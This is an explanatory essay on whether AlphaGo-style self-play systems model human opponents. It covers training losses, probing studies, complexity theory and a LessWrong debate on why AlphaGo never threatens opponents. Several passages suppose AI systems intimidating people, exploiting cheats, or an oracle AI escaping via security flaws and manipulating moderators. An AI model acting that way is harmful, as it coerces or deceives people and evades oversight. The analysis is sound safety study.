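# Do game-playing AI systems learn models of their human opponents? Self-play, imitation and simulated humans

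## How game-playing systems are trained, and what counts as a model of an opponent

Opponent modelling means predicting what another player will do, or what kind of player it is, and using that prediction to choose moves. The name dates from early work on chess and similar games, but researchers have since applied the methods to negotiation, robot soccer, tutoring software and self-driving cars. A program can win games without opponent modelling. Minimax, long the standard approach to chess, picks the move that does best against an opponent who always finds the strongest reply, and a minimax program can beat a grandmaster without any information about human players. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes a rival idea, dating back at least to the 1980s, that real players have biases and limited powers of calculation, and that a program with information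 about those limits can do better than minimax.

Whether a modern system contains such information depends largely on whose games it learned from. Some systems learn from recorded games between people, and others learn from self-play, which means playing against current or past copies of themselves. AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, used both. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

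### AlphaGo: human games first, then self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround territory and the other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can work through every continuation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo chooses moves by examining only a tiny fraction of them. AlphaGo uses two neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of weights that are adjusted during training. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. A tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, uses the policy network to choose which moves to explore and the value network to evaluate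 the resulting positions.

The policy network was first trained by imitation learning to predict the moves that people made in recorded games. The data were 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on KGS, an online Go server, by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. (Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* calls them professionals, but DeepMind's later paper labels the KGS data amateur games.) Each training step adjusted the weights to make the human's move slightly more probable. On positions outside the training data, the move the network rated most probable matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

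A copy of that network then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made moves from games it won more probable and moves from games it lost less probable. The designers drew each opponent at random from a growing pool of past versions, because a network that plays only its latest version can fit its play to that one opponent. After a day of training, about 1.3 million games, the new network beat the imitation network more than 80% of the time.

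The designers trained the value network on self-play games because it had memorised the results when they trained it on the KGS games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training data but 0.37 on new positions. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the 29 million positions from 160,000 games amounted to far fewer independent examples. The designers therefore generated about 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

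During a match, the program simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each step, it picks the move *a* with the highest *Q*(*a*) + *u*(*a*). Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result of the lines that have gone through that move so far, and *u*(*a*) is a bonus proportional to *P*(*a*)/(1 + *N*(*a*)), where *P*(*a*) is the policy network's probability for the move and *N*(*a*) is the number of earlier visits to it. The program uses this rule to choose moves for both colours, each time from the point of view of the side to move. It tries high-probability moves early, but keeps returning to them only if their results are good. At the end of each line, it averages the value network's estimate of the position with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game by a much cruder policy. After the simulations, it plays the most visited move.

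The probabilities *P*(*a*) came from the imitation network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suppose that people's choices cover a more diverse range of promising moves. AlphaGo therefore used a prediction of human moves in its matches, but it applied the prediction to both sides, to decide which moves to examine first. The playouts depend more on human habits, because their results make up half of each evaluation and the crude policy that plays both colours also learned from human games (it matches the human move 24.2% of the time). In an example from Scientific American, AlphaGo would prefer a 90% chance of winning by two stones to an 85% chance of winning by fifty. Such percentages describe a game in which the same program plays both sides, so they don't estimate how Lee Sedol would fare.

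### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: no human games

DeepMind then removed the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which has a single network with two outputs, a list of move probabilities **p** and a value *v*, and which starts from random weights. In every self-play position a search of 1,600 simulations produces its own distribution over moves, **π**, in proportion to the visits each move received. This is usually much better than the network's first guess. When the game ends, *z* records the winner as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

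*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the predicted value towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's probabilities towards the search's probabilities, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which provides better training targets for the next round. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

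In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and called the system AlphaZero. The main change for chess was that *v* now stood for the expected result, including draws. The chess network trained on 44 million games in nine hours, and in every game one search, guided by that one network, chose the moves for both players.

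The networks' inputs are as narrow as their training, and none includes the opponent's name, rating, clock or face. AlphaGo's policy network receives 48 grids of numbers that describe the board, with features such as where the stones are, how long ago each was played, how many empty points adjoin each group and which moves would capture something. AlphaGo Zero's network receives 17 grids, which show each side's stones in the current position and the seven before it, plus the colour to move. AlphaZero's chess input has 119 grids for the pieces over eight positions, repetitions, castling rights, the colour to move, the move count and the number of moves without progress. Even AlphaGo's own use of time and its decision to resign came from rules outside the networks. It resigned when its search estimated its chance of winning at below about 10%.

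The network's input does contain a little evidence about the opponent. Eight successive positions show the opponent's last four moves, and the current position reflects every move the opponent has made since the start. A network could in principle use this to estimate the opponent's skill, but training may not reward it for doing so.

### Equilibrium play, best response and exploitability

Self-play of this kind aims for equilibrium play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play guarantees the game's value, which is the result a player can secure on average whatever the other does. A best response is the strategy with the highest expected return against opponents whose strategies stay fixed (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022, *BRExIt*). A strategy's exploitability is how much it can lose to a best response.

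Rock-paper-scissors shows how the three differ. Suppose a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and an opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Always playing paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, for an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Equilibrium play, which picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, averages 0.

| Strategy | Average against the rock-heavy player | Average against its worst opponent |
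|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | −1 |
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 |

Always playing paper is the best response here, but it is also maximally exploitable, because it loses every round to someone who always plays scissors. If there is a one-in-five chance that the opponent will do that, the expected gain falls to 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.

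In one respect the example misleads. Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors earns nothing from the other player's fondness for rock, whereas in Go or chess a bad enough move turns a drawn or won position into a lost one, and equilibrium play collects the win without having predicted the mistake. This is how a system can beat people and contain nothing about them. What equilibrium play does not do is go looking for the mistake. If a position is lost against perfect play, every move in it has the same value, a loss, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the move that a person would find hardest to answer. (Actual programs only approximate equilibrium play, so their estimates do differ from move to move in such positions; but in self-play the estimates reflect what a copy of the program would find hard.)

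### What people mean by a model of the opponent

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another player as a function that takes some of the observed history of play and returns a prediction about that player. It may predict the player's next action, class of behaviour (such as "aggressive" or "defensive") or current goals. This definition is broad enough that two people can disagree over whether AlphaGo models its opponent and both be right, because they mean different predictions.

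The least demanding kind of opponent model predicts only the next move. AlphaGo's imitation network does this, but it predicts the move of a typical strong KGS player, so it returns the same probabilities for Fan Hui as for anyone else who reaches the same position by the same recent moves.

To infer who is playing, a system must also work out from the moves so far that the opponent is, say, weak, reckless or fond of early fights, and expect different moves as a result. This is clearly useful for networks trained on human players of all ranks, since a beginner and a master often answer the same position differently. It was less useful for AlphaGo's imitation network, whose training data came from a narrow band of ranks. It may still have helped somewhat, because 35.4% of the training games were handicap games, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones, a clue to the players' relative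 strength.

A separate kind of knowledge is about the opponent as a person, such as whether she is tired or afraid and how bad things must look before she resigns. The question of why AlphaGo never threatens to kill its opponent to force a resignation concerns this kind of knowledge.

A system can also be well fitted to an opponent without having any of the above. Suppose a program is trained by trial and error against the rock-heavy player. It will drift towards always playing paper, and the finished program may consist of a single instruction, "paper". The player's habits shaped that instruction during training. But the program contains neither the 50% figure nor any other fact about the player, even though an onlooker would say it understood its opponent. This is a learned response, meaning play that training has fitted to an opponent, whether or not the system represents that opponent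 internally.

A rock-paper-scissors program can keep a running count of the other player's throws and play whatever beats the most common one. Game theorists have studied a rule of this kind, called fictitious play, since 1951. The program starts with no information about the player. Against someone who mostly throws rock, it settles on paper after enough rounds, and it moves off paper if the player switches to scissors. The count is an opponent model in the plainest sense. Hernandez and colleagues built a counterpart that uses a neural network. They point out that ordinary AlphaZero-style training searches as though every player followed the system's own policy. Their variant adds a network output that predicts the opponent's moves, and the search uses those predictions on the opponent's turns. In Connect Four, against fixed opponents, variants with opponent models in the search learned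 stronger play than the ordinary method did.

### How to test for one

The obvious test of next-move prediction is how often the network's top choice is the move the person played. That accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of a network that has never seen human games. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained one network on KGS games and another of the same size by self-play alone, then tested both on games between professionals. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-taught one 49.0%; a larger self-taught network reached 51.3%. The self-taught networks could predict about half the moves presumably because strong players and strong programs often agree on the best move. Only the human-trained network's advantage over that baseline, about five points between networks of equal size, is evidence that it learned something about people in particular.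 The gap may well be wider for weaker players. The human-trained network scored 60.4% on new KGS games, but the paper gives no self-taught figure for those. Positions where people usually go wrong are a harder test, because playing strength alone does not help to predict an error.

A network might infer who is playing without this showing up in its accuracy figures. Researchers can look for such an inference directly with a probe, a simple classifier or formula trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts such as a passed pawn, mobility and king safety. They fed positions to the network and fitted linear probes to predict each concept from the numbers in each internal layer, at many points in training. As a control, they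 fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input. Many concepts were easier to read from the internal layers than from the input, which indicates that the network computes them, although it had learned from no human games.

Those are facts about chess positions, such as whether a pawn is passed, and they don't depend on who is playing. To test for a model of the opponent, a probe would have to target something like the opponent's rating. Even a successful probe wouldn't show that the network uses the rating to choose its move, because, as McGrath and colleagues stress, probes measure correlation and not causation. Rating also correlates with the quality of the position, which the network evaluates anyway, so a fair test would compare strong and weak players in positions of equal value.

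The remaining test is whether a system changes its play. If it infers something about its opponent and uses it, its moves should differ between opponents. But different opponents also steer the game into different positions, and any program plays different moves in different positions, so the comparison has to hold the position fixed and vary only the information the system has about the player. The paper-only program fails this test. The program that counts throws passes, but so would a simple rule such as "play whatever beats the last throw", which has no representation of the player's tendencies. Changed play and probes are therefore stronger evidence together than either is alone.

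The same comparison can test whether a system has information about a player beyond the board. The position and recent moves stay the same, but one player is rested and the other exhausted. The test is unnecessary for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero because the network's input would be identical in both cases. Exhaustion could affect such a system only through the bad moves it causes, and the system could then infer only that the moves are bad.

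## Why AlphaGo never tries to frighten its opponent: four answers

In *AI Safety, Anthropomorphizing, and Action Spaces*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, David Spies asks why AlphaGo never spells out a death threat in stones to scare its opponent into resigning. The moves would be legal, and a resignation counts as a win.

Spies criticizes the argument that a superintelligent AI will be smarter than people and can therefore think of anything they can, so they may as well picture it as an extremely clever human. His example is an oracle that recommends which stock to buy and can send requests to Wikipedia. People he has talked to seem to consider it dangerous because it might find an unknown security flaw and escape onto the internet, or send queries that manipulate Wikipedia's moderators into letting it out. Spies thinks this gives the system too much credit, and he cites AlphaGo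 as evidence.

### A model of the game with no people in it

Spies's explanation is that AlphaGo's model of the game contains no human psychology, and in particular nothing about how an opponent's concern for life and sanity competes with the wish to win. He rules out three other explanations. AlphaGo could make the threat, since it consists of ordinary moves. Lack of intelligence isn't the reason, because even infinite computing power wouldn't make the program do it. The problem also isn't that the board is too coarse for writing, because training on a much larger one wouldn't help.

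The way AlphaGo searches supports him. The program plays both colours in its simulated lines, so the simulated opponent never reads a word spelled in stones, panics and gives up. A stone placed only to complete a letter is therefore a wasted turn, and a longer search would only measure the loss more precisely. A larger board would fit longer messages, but the simulated opponent still couldn't read them.

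He also claims that a system will try to affect the physical world only if its training rewarded such effects from the start. To support this, he imagines a system that knows it is inside a training simulation. He thinks the relevant question is whether training would favour a system that does well on its training examples only when it expects a later copy to break out into the real world, not whether the system would like to break out. He conjectures that training wouldn't favour such a system, because the two objectives are different.

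These are separate claims, and AlphaGo can't show which of them matters more. A system could contain a lot of information about people without ever gaining anything by using it, or it could be rewarded for beating people before it had learned anything about them. AlphaGo's stated goal doesn't exclude intimidation, since it would still have won if Lee Sedol had resigned out of fear. But its self-play games had no opponent who could be frightened. The oracle is a harder case for Spies, because people wrote the text it reads, and much of that text is about people, their fears and the flaws in their software. He says only that he "would guess" that such a system has no model of exploits. AlphaGo is weak evidence for that guess, because its only input is a Go board.

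### Too little data about people

One commenter agrees that AlphaGo has no model of humans and attributes this to its training data. In self-play, AlphaGo faced only copies of itself. It also learned from recorded games of strong players, but these contain very little information for building a model that includes humans. The commenter adds that AlphaGo generalises far too poorly to infer what the data leaves out.

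This explanation makes the absence a matter of degree, because game records carry some traces of psychology. A player who loses a large group and then makes three wild moves reveals something about himself, and the 160,000 KGS games presumably include many such episodes. A far better learner might infer from them that the players dislike losing and play worse after a setback. Spies's remark about infinite computing power doesn't quite contradict this, because a longer search adds no information about people, whereas a better learner extracts more from the same records. But the remark and this explanation seem to lead to different predictions about a more capable successor to AlphaGo trained on the same games.

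The commenter also predicts that AlphaGo would learn intimidation reasonably well if it trained in the same way against a very accurate simulation of a human, especially if the simulated human were static and didn't learn from AlphaGo's play. The commenter doesn't explain why a static opponent would help, but a person who has once resigned to an empty threat may not do so again, and the tactic then stops working. A static opponent would give in every time, so every attempt would win and training would make AlphaGo more likely to use the tactic.

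In that case, training could have produced a learned response like the paper-only program's, with no representation of fear anywhere in the network. The prediction also depends heavily on the simulation being "very accurate". A simulation that reproduces how people place stones doesn't necessarily reproduce how they react to a threat, and KGS players presumably didn't use their stones to threaten each other.

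### No language, and no way to stumble on a threat

Another commenter guesses that AlphaGo makes no threats because it isn't an agent, or is at most a "partial agent", which makes it "a good sport". The commenter admits that this leaves open why it isn't an agent. The same comment later offers two better explanations. The first is that AlphaGo has no language. The commenter compares its position to that of someone trying to use a Go board to threaten aliens they have never seen and with whom they share no written language. The second is that tree search may work well for winning at Go but not for finding such messages.

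By a rough calculation, self-play was very unlikely to produce a readable threat by chance. Suppose a threat takes ten stones, which is a low estimate, since one legible letter can use that many. If a player put ten stones on random points of an empty 19-by-19 board, the chance of forming one particular shape would be about 1 in 9 × 10¹⁸. Even if a million different shapes worked as threats, the chance would be about 1 in 9 × 10¹², while AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run had only 4.9 million games. An incomplete threat brings no reward, so trial and error couldn't build one up gradually. In a match, the search would rarely explore such moves, because neither self-play nor human games train the policy network to favour letters.

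The commenter suggests starting small by adding a cheat code, so that spelling "I WIN" or a single swear word wins the game, and seeing which training methods discover it. A program trained on a database in which threats were an actual strategy might also use them. The commenter notes that AI systems have used "cheats" before when they were available, and doubts that a death threat is a good strategy.

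All this applies to written threats, and much less to intimidation by ordinary moves. A sudden invasion that a nervous player answers badly takes one stone, needs no language and gains an advantage within a few turns. A program trained against a nervous opponent could discover it by accident. Lack of language therefore explains why AlphaGo doesn't write threats on the board, but a similar program might still learn to unsettle people in other ways.

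### Winning without knowing the opponent

Game theory offers a reason that doesn't depend on what AlphaGo lacks, which is that a player strong enough to win anyway doesn't need to frighten anyone. The lecture notes *Monte Carlo Tree Search* describe a minimax policy as a bit pessimistic, since real opponents don't always find the best reply, but usable against any adversary. A threat works only against some adversaries, and one who ignores it gains a free move for every stone used to spell it out, so a player that has to do well against everyone won't make it.

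AlphaGo won so consistently that frightening its opponents could have added little. Andy Okun, who reported from the Future of Go summit in Wuzhen, China, says the AlphaGo Master version had gone 60 games unbeaten against top professionals before it met the Chinese champion Ke Jie there. Its way of winning was also close to the opposite of intimidation, since a player who wanted to demoralise an opponent would run up the score. According to Okun, professionals noticed that AlphaGo tended to play slowly when ahead, and in the first game of the match it let Ke Jie come within half a point. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, had already remarked during the Lee Sedol match that AlphaGo's games seemed even to human players and ended in wins for the machine. He later added that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game at least partly invalidated the post.

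The game-theoretic argument holds only while the game can still be won. In a lost position, equilibrium play offers no guidance, and it would help to know that the opponent scares easily or tires. AlphaGo reached such a position against Lee Sedol. The argument also concerns what a winning strategy needs, so it doesn't show whether a particular network has learned a model of people. It doesn't conflict with Spies, because AlphaGo may have been unable to frighten people and also have had no use for the ability.

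### Is a known opponent easier to beat?

Spies writes in a side note that Go with a sufficiently accurate model of the opponent's brain is only in NP, whereas Go without one is PSPACE-hard, so Go with the model is likely "easier". If he is right, a system with an accurate model of a person might be able to exploit that person more easily than it could play perfectly, and the main obstacle to exploitation would be the lack of such a model.

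NP and PSPACE are complexity classes, which group problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. For Go, the size is the *n* of an *n* × *n* board. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (Costa, 2018) defines both classes, along with P and EXPTIME. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. Sudoku is an example, because a completed grid is quick to check. PSPACE contains the problems that need only polynomial memory. They may take exponential time, since a computer can reuse memory and *n* binary cells can pass through 2ⁿ different states. EXPTIME contains all problems solvable in exponential time.

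Each class contains the ones before it: P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME (Minea, 2019, *PSPACE-Completeness. Games*). Of the three larger classes, only EXPTIME has been proved larger than P. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it, so Spies is right to say "likely". A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE.

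In 1980, Lichtenstein and Sipser's *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* proved that deciding who wins from an arbitrary position on an *n* × *n* board is PSPACE-hard. The proof takes logical formulas whose variables two players set in turn, and translates each into a Go position where Black has nearly surrounded a huge white group. The game depends on whether that group survives. White's only way out leads into a network of corridors. At each fork, one of the two players has a choice that corresponds to setting a variable, and anyone who strays from the expected replies loses within a few moves. Lichtenstein and Sipser caution that the result has no direct bearing on play from an empty board, and that a large enough table could in principle hold a winning strategy for the real 19-by-19 game.

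A miniature formula game shows what changes when the opponent is known. We set *a*, the opponent sets *b*, we set *c* and the opponent sets *d*, each to true or false. We win if both of these statements hold:

(*a* or not *b* or *c*) and (*b* or *d*)

An opponent who plays to win sets *b* and *d* to false, which makes the second statement false whatever we do. If we know that the opponent always chooses true, we set *a* to true and win. In a longer game against such an opponent, a list of our own choices is enough to prove that we can win. To check the list, we run the simulated opponent after each choice and look at the result. Spies makes this argument, and it is correct for this kind of opponent.

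However, it needs a fast simulation. A perfect Go player who always gives the same reply in the same position is completely predictable, but we would have to solve Go to simulate that player. We could win only from positions that are already winning for us, so deciding whether we can beat that player from a given position is the same problem as deciding who wins with best play.

The list of moves must also be short enough to check. Lichtenstein and Sipser could not prove a polynomial limit on the length of Go games, although games in practice seem never to approach *n*² moves. A fixed opponent in effect turns a two-player game into a one-player puzzle, and Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, give the typical difficulty of each:

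| | Polynomial limit on length | No such limit |
|---|---|---|
| One player | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two players | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

They list Go as EXPTIME-complete. Fixing the opponent typically makes the problem one class easier in both columns, but brings it down to NP only in the left-hand one. Games that never end can be much harder. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games* (2020) constructs an opponent that follows a computable rule and to which a best response exists, but no computer program can carry out that response.

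Randomness is the most serious problem for Spies's claim. Suppose the opponent in the miniature game tosses a fair coin for *b* and another for *d*. With *a* set to true, we lose only when both come up false, so we win three times in four. But in a longer game, our later choices should depend on how the earlier coins fell. The number of cases a full plan must cover doubles with every toss, so the plan is no longer a short list that someone can check. In *Games against nature*, Papadimitriou (1985) studied games of this kind, in which one player moves at random and the other must win with probability at least one half. According to Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, Papadimitriou's main result is that these games capture exactly the problems in PSPACE. So in general, playing optimally against an opponent who moves at random is just as hard as playing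 optimally against one who plays to win.

Settling for a rough answer doesn't support the claim either, because even that is hard to compute. Feigenbaum reports that the problem remains hard even when we are guaranteed that best play wins either at least two thirds of the time or at most one third. For random versions of the formula game, it is PSPACE-hard to tell cases where best play always wins from cases where it almost never does. *An Improved Exponential-Time Approximation Algorithm for Fully-Alternating Games Against Nature* (Drucker, 2020) improves on earlier methods of estimating the value of such games, but its method still takes exponential time.

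Papadimitriou's theorem covers this whole class of games, so it doesn't settle how hard Go is against one particular random player, but it does remove the general reason for expecting that problem to be in NP. People don't always make the same move in the same position, so a realistic simulation would have to draw its moves at random. If the player knew the random numbers in advance, the simulation would be predictable and Spies's check would work, but nobody has that information about a human being. Even if the problem were in NP, it might still not be easy, because the hardest problems in NP have no known fast solution. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) considers a player who makes better moves more often than worse ones, according to a known exponential formula. Finding the best strategy against that player is NP-hard even when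 one side's gain is the other's loss.

Spies also assumes that we have the simulation and can run it at will, but a system in training usually has to learn its opponent's habits by playing. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) shows that this is manageable if the opponent's choices depend only on the current position, because the task is then an ordinary one-player learning problem, but that learning a best response is computationally hard, assuming a widely held conjecture, if those choices can depend on anything earlier in the game. The harder case includes a player who is still upset about a blunder forty moves ago, and most of the people whom intimidation would affect.

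A program like AlphaGo would also face a practical obstacle, because its search stops long before the end of the game and relies on estimated values from there. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) gives an example in which the opponent has a known habit but acts on it just beyond the point where the search stops. The estimate at that point assumes a best response by the opponent, so the search returns equilibrium play and doesn't exploit the habit. An opponent model that only predicted moves inside AlphaGo's search would likewise miss later mistakes, unless the value network also accounted for them.

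The side note is therefore right when the opponent is predictable and quick to simulate and the game has a limited length. It doesn't show that exploiting an actual person is easier than playing well.

### Where the answers part

All four answers predict that AlphaGo won't write threats on the board, so we can't tell from its matches which answer is right. Their predictions differ when something in the training or the match changes.

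The answers differ on whether it matters that self-play leaves out people. Spies and the commenter who blames the data think this omission is why the program doesn't try to influence them. On the game-theoretic view, the omission doesn't hurt the program as long as it is winning. One could test this view by starting the program from a losing position, where knowledge of human mistakes should help.

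The commenters also disagree about human game records. The one who blames the data groups top players' games with self-play, because they contain almost nothing about humans beyond their moves. The one who stresses language thinks a program might pick up even threats if its database contained them. A network trained on many ordinary games might learn something in between, such as how strong a player is or what sort of mistake that player tends to make.

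Spies's claim about infinite computing power implies that no improvement in search can make up for a missing model of the opponent. The commenter's claim about poor generalisation allows that a better learner could build one from the same records. To test how far any knowledge of human players generalises, researchers could check whether a network trained on people's games can still predict their behaviour in situations those games don't cover.

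The last disagreement is over whether a system that exploits weaknesses in people's moves will also learn to exploit their psychology. A program can learn that people defend badly under attack without learning anything about fear. The commenter who blames the data expects intimidation to follow once the simulated human is accurate and never learns. Spies would expect it only if training rewards reactions of that kind. According to the other commenter, intimidation also requires a series of small steps, each of which wins games by itself.

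## What self-play in Go and chess teaches about the other player

Self-play rewards whatever works against a copy of the program. How much of this carries over to people depends on the quantity that AlphaZero's training reduces:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

As before, *z* is the result of a self-play game and *v* is the network's prediction of it. The search's distribution over moves is **π**, the network's own move probabilities are **p**, and its weights are θ.

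### The loss, term by term

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. Suppose similar Go positions come up in 100 self-play games and the side to move wins 55 of them. The average squared error is 0.55(1 − *v*)² + 0.45(−1 − *v*)², which simplifies to 1 − 0.2*v* + *v*². This is smallest at *v* = 0.10, the average result. In general, a win chance of *w* corresponds to *v* = 2*w* − 1. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues describe *v* as an estimate of the expected result from a position. The expected result depends on who is playing, and AlphaZero plays both sides of every game that supplies a *z*, so *v* estimates the result when both players play like AlphaZero.

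AlphaZero's self-play opponents play like recent versions of AlphaZero with some randomness added. In the training runs McGrath and colleagues studied, the network learned from the latest million self-play positions, which came from at least 30,000 games. The program added noise to its move probabilities and picked each of the first thirty moves at random, with probability proportional to how often the search had visited that move. This randomness makes the games more varied, but it isn't fitted to the mistakes people make.

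The second term is −Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*), summed over all moves *a*, and it is smallest when **p** equals **π**. If a search spends 90% of its visits on one move and 10% on another, the term is 0.69 for a network that gives each move a probability of 50%. It falls to 0.33 when the network's probabilities are 90% and 10%. The network learns to predict how its own search will divide its visits.

That search also has to choose the opponent's replies, and it uses the same network for them. The program always presents the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the network's input doesn't show which player is the program and which is the opponent. The network therefore applies whatever it learns about one to the other. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that modelling the opponent this way makes sense in training, where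 the program is playing itself.

The third term keeps the weights small and is unrelated to either player. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it is meant to prevent overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that the network does worse on new ones.

AlphaZero therefore has an opponent model in Albrecht and Stone's broad sense, since its network returns a probability for each of the opponent's moves, but it models every opponent as itself. KataGo, an open-source Go program that trains in much the same way, has a separate output for the opponent's next move. It learns that output from self-play too, and Wang and colleagues note that the output only speeds up training and isn't used to choose moves.

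### A move that frightens three people in ten

Suppose that in some Go position the best ordinary move wins 55% of self-play games. Another move starts a frightening but slightly unsound attack, and wins only 50%. Suppose also that 30% of people would resign as soon as they saw it, while the other 70% would play on as well as the program does. Against people, the frightening move wins with probability

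0.3 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.65

The move is clearly better against opponents who sometimes resign out of fear. But a copy of the program never does, so the move scores only 0.50 in self-play, and the program chooses the one worth 0.55.

Further training makes the program even less likely to play the move. The search spends few visits on a move with poor results, so the second term of the loss lowers the move's probability, and later searches visit it even less. The added noise still leads the program to try the move occasionally, but always against a copy that isn't frightened by it. More games bring the estimate closer to 0.50 but don't reduce the 0.15 error.

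Copies do resign in self-play, but because of a value estimate rather than fear. In 80% of the games in the runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, play ended early if the value estimate gave one side an expected score of 5% or less. A program can therefore make its copy resign only by reaching a position that the network rates as nearly lost for the copy, not by launching an attack that leaves the chances even.

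The example also shows how common such resignations must be before ignoring them costs anything. If an ordinary move wins with probability *w*, a frightening one wins with probability *w*′ against those who play on, and a fraction *q* of people resign, the frightening move is better when

*q* > (*w* − *w*′)/(1 − *w*′)

With 0.55 and 0.50, more than one person in ten would have to resign. However, this assumes that people who play on will play as well as the program, and they will probably play worse. If the program wins 98% of the time after the ordinary move, and 97% after the frightening one if the opponent plays on, more than a third would have to resign, so 30% is no longer enough. This fits the game-theoretic answer to Spies's question, that a program which would win anyway has little need to frighten anyone. A program that doesn't know about fear loses more winning chances when the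 game is close, for example because it has given its opponent a large handicap.

Self-play can teach a program to deceive when the deception also works on a copy of itself, as bluffing does in poker. The assumption that other players behave like the program is more harmful in games such as Diplomacy and Overcooked, where the program needs other people's cooperation.

### Human concepts in a network that saw no human games

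AlphaZero's network nevertheless contains much of what chess players know. McGrath and colleagues ran their probes on positions from 100,000 recorded human games. Some of the concepts they tested came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose designers coded them by hand. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and contested files. They scored each probe for a numerical concept on a scale from 0 (no better than always guessing the average) to 1 (a perfect prediction).

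Early in training, the probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. They began to improve after 16,000 of the million training steps, passed 0.75 by 64,000 steps when they read the middle layers, and levelled off at about 128,000. Many other concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps. The probes could tell with high accuracy whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatened checkmate. Probes for some other concepts failed, especially those involving pawns, such as how many stood on squares of the same colour as a bishop. A second training run gave very similar results.

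McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value estimate *v* from the concepts. Material, the balance of pieces on the board, became a useful predictor at about 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became useful only from about 32,000. When the researchers used only the differences in piece counts, the weights they found settled near the piece values that beginners learn. Material is also among the first things a human beginner learns, so up to this point AlphaZero's development looks similar to a person's.

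Its openings developed quite differently from those of human players. The researchers compared them with recorded games going back to 1475, using entropy to measure how evenly first moves were spread. Entropy is 0 bits if everyone makes the same move and 4.32 bits if all twenty legal first moves are equally common.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 0.33 bits (1400–1800) | 1.87 bits (end of the twentieth century) |
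| AlphaZero, three runs | 4.32 bits (untrained) | 2.76 to 3.02 bits (a million steps) |

Early players nearly always moved the king's pawn two squares, and later generations added alternatives. AlphaZero began with every move equally likely and discarded the bad ones, mostly between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. (The noise in its training games keeps some probability on every move, so the final figures in the two rows aren't strictly comparable.)

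The Ruy Lopez, a standard chess opening, shows what this means for predicting an opponent. Black's traditional third move is a pawn move, *a6*. Players long considered the main alternative, a knight move called the Berlin defence, slightly worse, until the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik championed it. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights. Two of the networks gave the Berlin defence probabilities of 93% and 89%. The other two gave it 6% and 8%, and put most of the rest on *a6*. Both replies are sound, so the choice hardly affects playing strength. But AlphaZero's search also uses the network to predict its opponent's moves. Two programs trained by the same method would therefore make opposite predictions about the person playing Black, because of chance in training rather than anything about that person.

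All the concepts in the study describe the position rather than a player. The threat of checkmate comes closest to describing a player. McGrath and colleagues correctly infer from it that the network looks ahead to the opponent's possible moves and their consequences, but any opponent in that position could make those moves. The chance of missing the checkmate depends on the player, and a beginner may well miss it. Estimating that chance wouldn't help AlphaZero in training, because it plays against a copy of itself, which would hardly ever miss a checkmate in one move.

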